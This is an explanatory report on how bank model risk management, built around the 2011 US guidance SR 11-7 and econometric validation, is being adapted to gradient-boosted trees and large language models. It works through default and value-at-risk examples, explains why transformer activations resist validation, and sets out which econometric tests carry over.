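# How model risk management is being adapted to large, opaque AI models

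## How banks check econometric models

Banks use quantitative models to decide who receives a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. Model risk management is the governance, validation and monitoring that banks use to limit the harm these models can cause. It developed around econometric models, which are statistical models with a specified equation and estimated coefficients, such as a regression that predicts loan default. In the United States, it took its standard form in April 2011, when two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that contained it.

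### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. The inputs may be partly or wholly expert judgment, provided the output is a number. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. A model can be wrong because of errors in its theory, data, arithmetic or code. A bank can also misuse a sound model, for instance by applying it to a new product or by continuing to use it after customers have changed their behavior.

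A small error can contribute to a large loss. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on a position in credit derivatives. In its own report, the bank partly blamed one faulty spreadsheet formula, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). The formula lowered the value-at-risk of the office that held the position. Value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, commonly on one trading day in a hundred.

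The agencies' main remedy was "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Reviewers need all three qualities. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's approval has little incentive to find fault, and one without authority over the developers cannot get faults fixed. The agencies also expected banks to examine riskier models more closely. They said that model risk grows with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and the size of its possible impact, and that models sharing data or assumptions can fail together.

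Much of this predated 2011. The OCC had issued guidance on validating models in May 2000, and the Federal Reserve had covered validation in a 2009 letter on market risk. The joint guidance widened the scope from validation to the whole life of a model. It called on banks to keep an inventory of their models, document each one well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand it, have the board or its delegates approve the policies, and have internal auditors check that staff followed them. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), tied the effort expected of each bank to its size, complexity and use of models. When the OCC (2011) announced the guidance, its senior deputy comptroller for economics, Mark Levonian, said that banks should treat model risk "like other risks".

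Banks of every size classify regressions as models under the US guidance SR 11-7, according to *Explainability Challenges Are a Growing Concern for Bank Governance of AI*, an article from RMA, an association of bank risk managers. Few other countries have comparable guidelines. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) of the Bank for International Settlements, lists Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom alongside the United States.

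### The parts of validation

In validation, people sufficiently independent of a model's developers critically review whether the model is sound and fit for its use. The Federal Reserve and OCC divided validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7, keeps this division.

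To check conceptual soundness, validators ask whether the model's assumptions, choice of variables and data justify its intended use, and they compare its design with published research and alternative approaches. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring begins once the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the code and data feeds still work as designed, and that products, customers and markets still match the conditions the model was built for. The agencies asked banks to review every model at least once a year. They also said that a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are resolved.

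### A default model worked by hand

A small example shows how much a validator can see in an econometric model. Take a regression that estimates whether a borrower will default from two facts, the ratio of debt to income and the number of missed payments:

log-odds of default = −3 + 2 × debt ratio + 0.7 × missed payments

The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of no default, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A borrower with a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments has log-odds of −3 + 1 + 1.4 = −0.6. The borrower's probability of default is therefore 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%.

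Every number the model computes between its inputs and its final output of 35% is an intermediate result, and each has a meaning that someone can test.

| Term | Contribution | What a validator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3 | A borrower with no debt and no missed payments has a default probability of 4.7%. Do the bank's records of such borrowers agree? |
| Debt ratio of 0.5 | +1.0 | More debt should raise risk, and it does. A rise of 0.1 in the ratio multiplies the odds by 1.22. Is that plausible? |
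| Two missed payments | +1.4 | Each missed payment roughly doubles the odds. Does the default rate climb that fast in the data? |
| Sum | −0.6 | Does the bank's computer system also return 35% for this borrower? |

The sign of a coefficient is the quickest thing to check. In a model that predicts default, a negative coefficient on missed payments would imply that people who miss payments are safer borrowers, and the validator would look for miscoded data or another variable that already captures the effect. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) recommends inputs that consistently move the prediction in one direction, partly because they make this check possible.

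The validator next checks whether an estimate is statistically significant or could be a fluke of the sample. Suppose the coefficient of 2 on the debt ratio has a standard error, a measure of its sampling uncertainty, of 0.4. The estimate is then five standard errors from zero, which chance alone would almost never produce. If the standard error were 1.5, the estimate would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero, short of the conventional threshold of 1.96, and the validator could reasonably ask why the variable is in the model.

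When inputs move together, a problem called collinearity, developers cannot tell from the data which of them is responsible for an effect. Suppose the developers add further measures of indebtedness, and the other inputs now account for 90% of the variation in the debt ratio. The variance of the debt ratio's coefficient rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, so its standard error rises by the square root of ten, from 0.4 to about 1.3. A coefficient of 2 then no longer passes the test. The model may still predict well, but that coefficient is not a reliable measure of debt's effect.

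Validators use residuals, the gaps between predictions and outcomes, to find faults in the form of the equation. Among 1,000 borrowers to whom the model assigns a 35% probability of default, a validator expects about 350 defaults, give or take 15 or so by chance if the defaults are independent. If 450 default, and the excess is almost entirely among borrowers with very high debt ratios, the assumption that the log-odds of default change linearly with the debt ratio does not hold at high ratios. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, expects similar evidence for regressions in market risk models. Under its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, banks should show how well such a regression fits and produce diagnostics on its coefficients. A bank that assumes the residuals are uncorrelated should be able to demonstrate that too.

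Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs and observing how its output changes. In this model, raising the borrower's debt ratio from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the default probability from 35% to 40%. Adding a third missed payment instead increases it to 52%. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to vary several inputs at once as well, because changing one at a time can miss interactions between them. This model's equation has no interaction term, so the two changes together must add 0.2 and 0.7 to the log-odds, for a probability of 57%. The validator can calculate this before running the test, and any other result points to an error in the code.

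In benchmarking, validators compare a model's inputs and outputs with those from another source, such as a credit bureau's data or a vendor's model. A bank may also build a challenger model, a second model for the same task. Differences are a reason to investigate, though the error may be in the benchmark, and the agencies warned against taking too much comfort from agreement. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest comparing a model with a more complex one, to see how much accuracy it gives up, and with a simpler one, to see whether its added complexity is justified.

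Back-testing compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. If they estimated the equation on loans up to 2022, the validator can forecast defaults in 2023 and compare the forecast with the number that occurred. The Federal Reserve and OCC did not accept a good fit to the original data as a substitute, nor a good result on a holdout sample (data set aside when the developers estimated the model). When the forecast is wrong, the pattern of errors can suggest which term in the equation to examine. More defaults than forecast at every level of debt and missed payments suggest that the constant is too low, perhaps because the economy has weakened. If the excess occurs only among borrowers with missed payments, it suggests that 0.7 is too small.

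Many of these tests continue after approval. Banks also monitor overrides, cases where a loan officer rejects the model's answer. If officers override the model often, or if their overrides regularly improve the results, it probably needs revision. A bank that buys a model from a vendor may not have access to the code, so the agencies advised relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which need only inputs and outputs.

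### Tracing a failed value-at-risk back-test

Value-at-risk models have many more parts than the default model, but a bank can still trace a failure to one of them. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) had banks back-test these models by counting exceptions, the days on which the loss was larger than that day's value-at-risk. A model set to cover 99% of days should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, put a bank in a green zone for up to four exceptions, an amber zone for five to nine and a red zone for ten or more. The capital multiplier rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model.

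The number of exceptions alone cannot show whether a model is accurate. According to the Basel Committee, an accurate model will have five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years by chance, while a model that covers only 97% of days will have fewer than five in 12.8% of years. Banks must therefore explain each exception. RBS's trading unit had five in 2018, and its capital requirement rose. Risk.net's report *VAR model under scrutiny as RBS's breaches spike* lists losses from volatile interest rates and inflation, and a re-marking of the sterling inflation curve, among the causes.

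Stale price data is a typical cause of excess exceptions, and an invented example shows how banks search for it. A trading desk holds $100 million of a bond index whose daily changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%. The correct 99% value-at-risk is 2.33 standard deviations, or $2.33 million. But the price feed into the risk model froze 125 trading days ago and nobody noticed, so half of the 250 daily changes in the model's history are now zero. The measured variance halves, which lowers the measured volatility to 0.71% and value-at-risk to $1.64 million, enough to cover losses on only 95% of days. Such a model would average 12 or 13 exceptions a year and would fall in the red zone about 80% of the time.

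The analysts start by running the back-test separately for each trading desk, which shows where the exceptions come from. On one of the bad days the index fell 2% and the desk lost $2 million. They then compare three versions of that day's result, all of which the Basel Committee requires banks to compute:

- The actual profit or loss, which includes trades made during the day, is −$2 million.
- The hypothetical profit or loss, which revalues the previous evening's positions at the new market prices, is also −$2 million. Trading during the day was therefore not the cause.
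- The risk-theoretical profit or loss, which comes from the risk model's own valuation engine, is zero.

The hypothetical and risk-theoretical figures differ, so the risk model is missing a risk factor, values the bonds wrongly or receives bad data. To find out which, the analysts feed the trading desk's prices into the risk model's engine. If the engine now returns −$2 million, it works and the model's original price series was at fault. If it does not, they check the engine and its risk factors. If the two figures had agreed from the start, the analysts would have suspected the model's estimates of volatility and correlation, or chance.

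To fix the problem, staff replace the frozen series, recompute value-at-risk and run the back-test again. Routine controls should have caught it sooner. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to update their data at least monthly and preferably daily, to regularly reconcile the risk model's prices with those of the trading desk, and to use data that do not understate volatility.

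The Risk.net commentary *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math* treats this ability to find and fix a component as the foundation of traditional model risk management. Its examples are a stale data series and a weak revaluation model. Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as Acting Comptroller from 2021 to 2025, likewise writes in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* that a risk manager can take conventional models apart "like mechanical watches" to find and fix the broken piece.

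### Terms for larger models

The default model above has three parameters, which are numbers that the model's developers estimate from data: −3, 2 and 0.7. Banks now also use models with far more parameters.

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the debt ratio exceeds 0.4, and assigns a prediction to each final group. A gradient-boosted tree model adds together many small trees, often hundreds, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The idea goes back to the late 1980s, when the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether weak prediction rules could be combined into a strong one. Jerome Friedman introduced gradient boosting machines about a decade later, as RMA recounts.

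A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. One unit could do the same arithmetic as the default model. For the borrower above, it would compute −0.6, which ReLU would turn into 0. A unit's output is called its activation. Units that work side by side form a layer, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as its inputs.

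A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters, trained to predict text and used for many tasks. It processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. It writes a reply one token at a time, repeating this calculation for each one.

### Interpretability and explainability

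The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" recur in debates over whether banks may rely on such models, but writers use them inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. They treat interpretability as a related idea and cite IBM's distinction, in which interpretability concerns a model's inner workings and explainability concerns the reasons for its output. They also note that no definition of explainability is generally accepted. US regulators, for example, have defined it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to what IBM calls interpretability.

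The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two words the other way round. In its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*, explainability concerns how a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. A bank's promise of an "interpretable" model may therefore mean different things to readers of the FSI and of NIST.

The default model is both interpretable and explainable in the FSI's sense. Anyone can follow its arithmetic, and a loan officer can tell the borrower that two missed payments added 1.4 to the log-odds and the debt ratio added 1.0. If a neural network turned down the same borrower, a separate method could produce a list of reasons to explain the decision, but the network would be uninterpretable because nobody at the bank could follow its calculation.

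## Why a neural network's intermediate results are hard to read

### Four conditions for a checkable result

A validator can check an intermediate result separately from the rest of a model when it meets four conditions:

- It has a name, meaning a description that a banker would recognise.
- It has an expected sign or range, so that some values would point to an error.
- It has a known place in the calculation. A reader can tell which quantities produce it and what it does to later ones.
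- It has a test of its own, meaning data that could show this result to be wrong even if the final output looked right.

In the regression that predicts default, the term 0.7 × missed payments meets all four conditions. It is the contribution of missed payments, it should be positive, it enters only one sum, and the bank can compare it with the default rates of borrowers who missed one payment and those who missed two. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a similar property "decomposability", which means that a person can give an intuitive explanation of every input, parameter and calculation in the model.

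A gradient-boosted tree model meets only some of the conditions. Suppose its first tree adds 0.9 to the log-odds of every borrower with a missed payment. That is too much for borrowers with little debt, so the second tree subtracts 0.3 from those with a missed payment and a debt ratio below 0.3. The −0.3 can be named, since the tree's splits define the group it applies to, and it has a clear place in a sum. But it is negative only because the second tree corrects the first, not because missed payments make these borrowers safer. The bank's records also contain nothing to compare it with, because a different first tree would have required a different correction. With 300 trees, a borrower's score is the sum of 300 such numbers. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that, by convention, researchers class single decision trees as transparent and random forests,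 which also combine many trees, as opaque.

### One token's path through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which each token's activations can draw on those of earlier tokens. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a recent example whose weights (the parameters that multiply a network's inputs) anyone can download. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the dimensions. Suppose a bank enters the text "The borrower missed two payments, so the loan is" and the model has to supply the next word. The token "is" goes through these steps:

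1. The model looks up "is" in a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and retrieves a list of 7,168 numbers. This list is the same wherever "is" occurs.
2. In the first layer, a step called attention gives each earlier token a weight and blends information from those tokens into the list. The numbers for "is" can now reflect the fact that the borrower missed payments.
3. The list then goes through a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In all but one of the layers, a small routing calculation picks 16 out of 896 sub-networks, called experts, to do this work, and two further experts process every token. A different token may go to different experts.
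4. The model repeats the attention and feed-forward steps through 93 layers, each with its own weights.
5. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the last list, and the software draws a token, perhaps "risky".

In a standard transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, so the layers do not form a simple chain. In Kimi K3, each step instead takes a weighted blend of up to nine lists, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). These are the original list for the token, summaries of completed blocks of layers, and the running total of the current block. The weights depend on the text, so the route from one layer to a later one also varies.

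Multiplying the model's 93 layers by its width of 7,168 gives 666,624 activations passed between layers for one token. A validator who spent a minute on each would need about 11,000 hours, or more than five working years, to review a single token such as the word "is". A loan application of 2,000 tokens would produce 1.3 billion of these activations. The count excludes activations inside the layers, where the 16 chosen experts alone compute another 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 each time a token passes through them. K3.1 Pro, the updated model that Moonshot released in November 2026, still has 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

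The count of intermediate numbers depends on a model's design as well as its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller than Kimi K3, with 1.6 trillion parameters against 2.8 trillion, and has only 61 layers, each as wide as Kimi K3's. But it passes four lists of numbers between layers instead of one (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), which makes 61 × 7,168 × 4 = 1,748,992 numbers per token.

A transformer's activations are hard to read partly because there are so many of them, and partly because they have no labels or supporting documents. A large bank's ledger also contains millions of numbers, but auditors can check it by computer because every entry has both.

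| Condition | Regression term | Value from one boosted tree | Activation between transformer layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes, from the tree's questions | None |
| Expected sign or range | Yes | Rarely, since it corrects earlier trees | None |
| Place in the calculation | One term in a sum | One term in a sum | Exact position known, but it can affect almost everything after it |
| Test of its own | Yes | No | No |

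### Concepts that share activations

It would be convenient if each activation stood for one concept, such as missed payments. In large language models this seems to be rare. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names. (A neuron is a single unit of the network.)

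A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to compress five properties of its input into two activations and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their patterns arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

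The pentagon shows why a validator cannot read such activations one at a time. Suppose the five properties were facts about a borrower:

| Fact | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Self-employed | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Recently divorced | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Loan for a farm | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Flood damage | 0.31 | −0.95 |

All five facts change activation 1, so no single fact's name fits it. A value of 0.31 could come from self-employment or from flood damage. For a self-employed borrower with flood damage, the two rows add up to activations of 0.62 and 0, the same as a weak signal of missed payments. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The next layer can filter some of it out by subtracting 0.31 from the missed-payments signal and applying ReLU. This removes the false signal when only one of the two facts is present but leaves 0.31 when both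 are.

A network can tolerate such errors if the facts rarely occur together. If each fact is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, a given pair is present together 1% of the time. Larger networks also have far more directions available. A list of 7,168 numbers has only 7,168 directions exactly at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with the length of the list.

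According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, rare concepts are the most likely to share activations. This is a problem for lenders because the decision on an individual loan may depend on an unusual fact, such as a disputed inheritance.

It is uncertain how much of the mixing in real models comes from superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, some of which also developed neurons with a single meaning. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some mixed neurons. Whatever the cause, a validator cannot separate the overlapping concepts by reading the list of activations. Researchers have developed methods that try to separate them.

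### Effects that belong to no single input

In the default regression, each missed payment adds 0.7 to the log-odds whatever the borrower's debt. A neural network has no such fixed contributions. Take a single unit that computes

ReLU(2 × debt ratio + 0.7 × missed payments − 2).

For a borrower with a debt ratio of 0.5, the first missed payment has no effect, because the sum is still negative and ReLU turns it into zero. The second raises the output to 0.4, and the third raises it by another 0.7. For a borrower with a debt ratio of 0.9, the first missed payment adds 0.5. A validator therefore has no single number for the effect of a missed payment to compare with the data.

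Any rule for dividing the result between the inputs, such as half each, is also arbitrary. A debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments together give an output of 0.4, but either one alone would give zero.

A reader can work out these cases by hand for a single unit. In a deep network, thousands of units take their inputs from thousands of others, so whether any one unit responds depends on many earlier thresholds. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that nobody can definitively attribute a deep network's output to combinations of its inputs.

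Developers accept intermediate results that are hard to read because combining inputs makes models more accurate. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains that tree ensembles and deep networks can outperform models that add up a separate curve for each input because they also capture interactions between inputs. If debt raises the risk of default more for people who have missed payments, a model that ignores this interaction will misjudge their risk.

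### Different weights for the same function

Two networks can give the same answer for every possible borrower while all their internal numbers differ. Suppose the unit above outputs 0.4 and the next layer multiplies it by 3, giving 1.2. A developer could double every parameter in the unit, so that it outputs 0.8, and halve the next multiplier to 1.5, which still gives 1.2. A validator could not tell the two models apart by testing their outputs, and so has no basis for expecting 0.4 rather than 0.8.

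The activations passed between a transformer's layers can be changed more drastically. A developer could replace two activations, 0.4 and 1.0, with their sum, 1.4, and their difference, −0.6, and adjust the next weights to recover the originals. Neither number would then mean what it meant before. Elhage and colleagues show more generally that applying any invertible matrix to the activations and undoing it in the weights that follow leaves the model identical. They therefore see no reason to expect an individual activation to have a meaning. Inside a layer, a developer can still reorder or rescale the units without changing any output, but cannot mix them freely, because ReLU acts on each unit's sum separately.

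Lipton points out that training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, so two teams that fit the default equation to the same data should both get −3, 2 and 0.7, as long as no input duplicates another. If they instead trained a neural network from different random starting values, they would normally end up with different weights. A validator's finding that the 3,000th activation in layer 40 rises with a borrower's debt would therefore probably not hold after the network was retrained from a new start.

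There is some evidence that the underlying concepts are more stable than the numbers. Elhage and colleagues cite studies that found neurons responding to the same properties in separately trained networks. A validator might therefore hope to find the same concept in each new version of the model, but would have to search for it every time.

### No data to compare an activation with

Back-testing works because the actual outcome eventually becomes known, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Many intermediate results in econometric models can be checked in a similar way. For example, a house price forecast inside a mortgage model can be compared with actual house prices.

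No such series exists for an activation. If the 3,000th activation in layer 40 is 0.83 for a certain loan application, no bank record or survey shows what it should have been. The developers never specified a value. Training adjusted the weights to improve the final prediction, and the activations were whatever those weights produced.

Researchers would at least need an agreed list of the concepts to look for, and they do not have one. Elhage and colleagues call such a concept a "feature" and considered three definitions of it. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, a property that people can understand, excludes anything a network might detect before scientists do, such as an unknown chemical structure that helps to predict the shape of proteins. The third, which they adopted provisionally, is a property to which a sufficiently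 large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular. A validator cannot directly test whether a property meets it, because the larger network is hypothetical.

### Complexity, secrecy and lack of expertise

People call a model opaque for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

Secrecy is a common cause of opacity. Vendors may be unwilling to explain how a proprietary model works or how they trained it. For example, a vendor may sell a bank an ordinary regression and refuse to disclose its coefficients. The bank then cannot check them, but disclosure would solve the problem completely. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the use of third-party models.

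Sometimes a result is hard to read because the reader lacks expertise. A bank director who has never studied statistics may not understand log-odds, but a colleague can explain them in an afternoon. Customers need an even simpler explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest telling a rejected applicant what change would have led to approval, such as an average debt 15% lower.

Complexity makes a neural network's intermediate results hard to read even when the developer has disclosed everything and the reader is an expert. Since July 2026, anyone with enough hardware has been able to run Kimi K3 and print all 666,624 activations for a token, but the printout would be unreadable. More expertise would not help much. *Toy Models of Superposition*, written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, which builds large language models, reports that neurons with a clean meaning seem rare in such models.

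A bank that buys access to a proprietary language model can face all three problems at once. It cannot see the weights, may have no staff who could analyse them, and could not follow the calculation even if it hired such staff. Better contracts and more specialists can still help the bank learn how the developer tested the model and what data went into it. Publishing the weights does not answer those questions, because developers of large language models often keep their training data and methods private.

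### Unreadable regressions and readable networks

Researchers disagree about whether a model's type determines how readable it is. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* claims that a person can always grasp a linear regression or a decision tree as a whole, but never a neural network. Lipton argues that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable, and that a regression with very many variables, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network.

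Whether a model is readable depends on what the reader has to do with it. Lipton's first test, which he calls simulatability, is whether a person could work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time. A regression with 400 variables fails this test, at least for someone with pen and paper. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. A decision tree can be easy to follow for one case but hard to follow as a whole. A tree with 20 levels of questions can sort borrowers into over a million final groups, but it takes at most 20 questions to place any one borrower.

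The variables in a large regression can also be hard to name, and the signs of their coefficients hard to interpret. To match the accuracy of neural networks, developers often build elaborate variables by hand, such as the six-month change in a borrower's card balance relative to the regional median, capped at some maximum. Few loan officers could predict whether the coefficient of such a variable should be positive. Even the coefficient of a familiar variable can change sign when other variables are added. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated. Significance tests also become less informative when there are many variables. If 400 variables had no real effect, about 20 would still pass a test at the 5% level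 by chance.

A regression with 400 variables is much easier to check than a transformer, though Lipton is right that the label "regression" guarantees very little. Each variable has a definition in code that a validator can read and recompute. Each enters one sum, so removing it changes the score predictably if the other coefficients stay fixed. The bank can discard variables it cannot justify and re-estimate the equation. Lipton himself considers it uncontroversial that linear models have the more transparent training process.

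At the other extreme, some neural networks are easy to read. One with no hidden layers, meaning no units between its inputs and its output, can be the default regression under another name. Adding one hidden unit need not change much:

log-odds of default = −3 + 2 × debt ratio + 0.7 × missed payments + 3 × ReLU(debt ratio − 0.6)

The new unit measures how far the debt ratio exceeds 0.6. For a borrower at 0.8, it outputs 0.2 and adds 0.6 to the log-odds. A higher output should mean higher risk, the output enters only one sum, and the bank can test it against defaults among heavily indebted borrowers, so the unit meets all four conditions. Training a network with a few dozen units, each drawing on every input, would be unlikely to produce a unit this easy to interpret.

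## Judging whether a model's design is sound when its working cannot be followed

Unreadable intermediate results make it hard to judge a model's conceptual soundness, for reasons that form a short argument:

1. Validators must judge whether a model's working justifies its use.
2. For econometric models, they do this by examining intermediate results.
3. Large AI models have few intermediate results that anyone can examine.
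4. So either banks cannot validate large AI models, or conceptual soundness must mean something other than a check of the working.

Each of the premises is open to objection.

### Why accurate outputs may not be enough

A bank might object that the way a model works seems unimportant as long as its outputs are right, for example when its forecasts of default match the defaults that occur.

Outcomes arrive late and reflect only the conditions that have occurred so far. Suppose a government lets borrowers pause their repayments for two years. Hardly anyone defaults, however indebted, and a bank estimates its default model on data from the first 18 months. The model does well in a back-test on the remaining six months. When the pause ends, heavily indebted borrowers start to default, and the model fails to predict this. Had the model been a regression, a validator would have seen a coefficient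 on the debt ratio of perhaps 0.1 instead of 2, and would have asked why debt mattered so little.

The Federal Reserve and OCC recognised in 2011 that models with long forecast horizons take a long time to back-test. They told banks to add early-warning measures in the meantime, but not as a substitute for back-testing.

A better objection is that banks may sometimes use a model without fully validating it. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that could not complete the necessary work because of scarce data "or other limitations" could document this, tell senior management and apply compensating controls, such as human review or a limit on use. But the agencies had new models and new applications particularly in mind, and although data accumulate over time, a neural network does not become easier to understand.

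### Checks that never depended on intermediate results

Besides checking intermediate results, validators of econometric models can review the documentation, the data and the choice of method before a model scores any loans.

Banks have also long relied on judgments whose intermediate steps no validator can inspect. A credit officer may rate the quality of a company's management from 1 to 5, and the bank may feed that rating into a model. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked validators to assess the logic behind such judgments and to compare the results with outcomes. The agencies also let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking for vendors' models.

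These precedents apply only partly to large language models. A validator can question the credit officer, whose mistakes affect only the companies that officer rates, while a model can repeat a mistake across the whole bank. Vendors had to give banks evidence explaining a product's components and design, but the developer of a large language model cannot explain the model's activations in this way.

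Readable intermediate results are most useful for finding faults in a model, but they do not prove that it is sound. The agencies warned that statistical tests often cannot settle whether a hypothesis is true, and a coefficient can have the expected sign for the wrong reason.

### Too many equations to read

Sudjianto and Zhang dispute the claim that neural networks are unreadable. They point out that a network of ReLU units is exactly linear between its thresholds, so each borrower's score comes from an ordinary linear equation. The small network from the previous section, which adds 3 × ReLU(debt ratio − 0.6) to the default regression, amounts to two equations:

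- For debt ratios up to 0.6, log-odds = −3 + 2 × debt ratio + 0.7 × missed payments.
- For debt ratios above 0.6, log-odds = −4.8 + 5 × debt ratio + 0.7 × missed payments.

A validator can check both in the usual way. But the number of equations grows quickly with the number of inputs. A single layer of 30 units can produce up to 466 equations from two inputs and about 1.05 billion from 20. No bank has that many borrowers, so most of the equations would apply to one person or to nobody, and the validator would have no group of loans on which to test their coefficients. An equation can help explain one applicant's score but is little use for judging the model as a whole. Transformers do not reduce to linear equations, because attention multiplies activations together.

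### Which econometric tests carry over

The argument also makes no distinction between kinds of large AI model. Many of the econometric tests still apply to a boosted tree model that a bank trains on its own loans, but few apply to a language model bought from a vendor. Some of the replacements below come from Sudjianto and Zhang, and others from *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at the US bank Wells Fargo.

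| Test | What it assumes | Boosted trees | Language models | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a coefficient | Each input moves the output in one direction, known in advance | No coefficients, but developers can force the output to move in one direction | Fails, because the input is text | Pairs of files that differ in one fact |
| Statistical significance | A specified equation whose estimates have known sampling errors | Fails | Fails | Trees: refitting on resampled data. Language models: error margins on test scores |
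| Collinearity | Each coefficient measures a separate effect | No coefficients to distort, but overlapping inputs still blur which one matters | No clear equivalent | Removing an input or a passage and comparing the results |
| Residuals | Each prediction has an outcome to compare with it | Survives | Survives for tasks with a right answer | Grouping similar texts and looking for groups with many errors |
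| Sensitivity analysis | A reviewer can say roughly how far the output should move | Survives in part, since outputs jump at thresholds | Survives in part | Rewordings that should leave the answer unchanged |
| Benchmarking | Another model does the same task, with comparable outputs | Survives | Survives in part, since two good summaries can differ | Grading by people, or by software checked against people |
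| Back-testing | Outcomes come from a period the developers did not use | Survives | Survives for forecasts, if the training text did not contain the outcomes | Expert grading of a sample of outputs |
| Comparison with theory | The equation expresses a claim about borrowers | Survives for the choice of inputs only | Fails | Research on the strengths and weaknesses of the underlying model |
| Data review | The bank can see the training data | Survives | Usually fails | Review of the bank's own test data |

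Refitting a boosted-tree model on many random samples gives much of the information a significance test would. Suppose a bank refits its model 200 times, each time on a new random sample of its loans, and an extra missed payment raises the average predicted risk in 199 of the 200 versions. The effect is then unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling. Sudjianto and Zhang also recommend retraining the model with different random starting values and investigating if its performance varies much.

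Sensitivity analysis needs more care with trees than with a regression. If the trees split on debt ratios of 0.40 and 0.55 and nowhere in between, raising a borrower's ratio from 0.41 to 0.54 does not change the score, while raising it from 0.54 to 0.56 may change the score sharply. A jump like that would suggest an error in a regression, but it may be normal in a tree model.

The substitute checks used on language models are weaker because they cover only the cases that validators try. Suppose validators add one missed payment to each of 500 loan files and find that the model's risk rating never falls. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate among similar files could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the model would rate 600 of 100,000 applicants as safer for having missed a payment. The coefficient of 0.7 in the default regression rules out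 this error for every borrower.

### Firms that kept their existing frameworks

Some practitioners doubt that AI poses much of a problem for model risk management. For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed people at nine UK financial firms between June and August 2023. Four of the firms had adopted AI without changing how they managed risk. Three of them, two asset managers and a wealth manager, used AI to improve the predictions of existing investment models. They already tested their models extensively, and staff checked outputs before acting on them. A developer at one firm said that "black box models have been going for 30 years". The fourth firm used a Microsoft tool to automate back-office work, and had adapted its controls years earlier for automation that didn't use AI.

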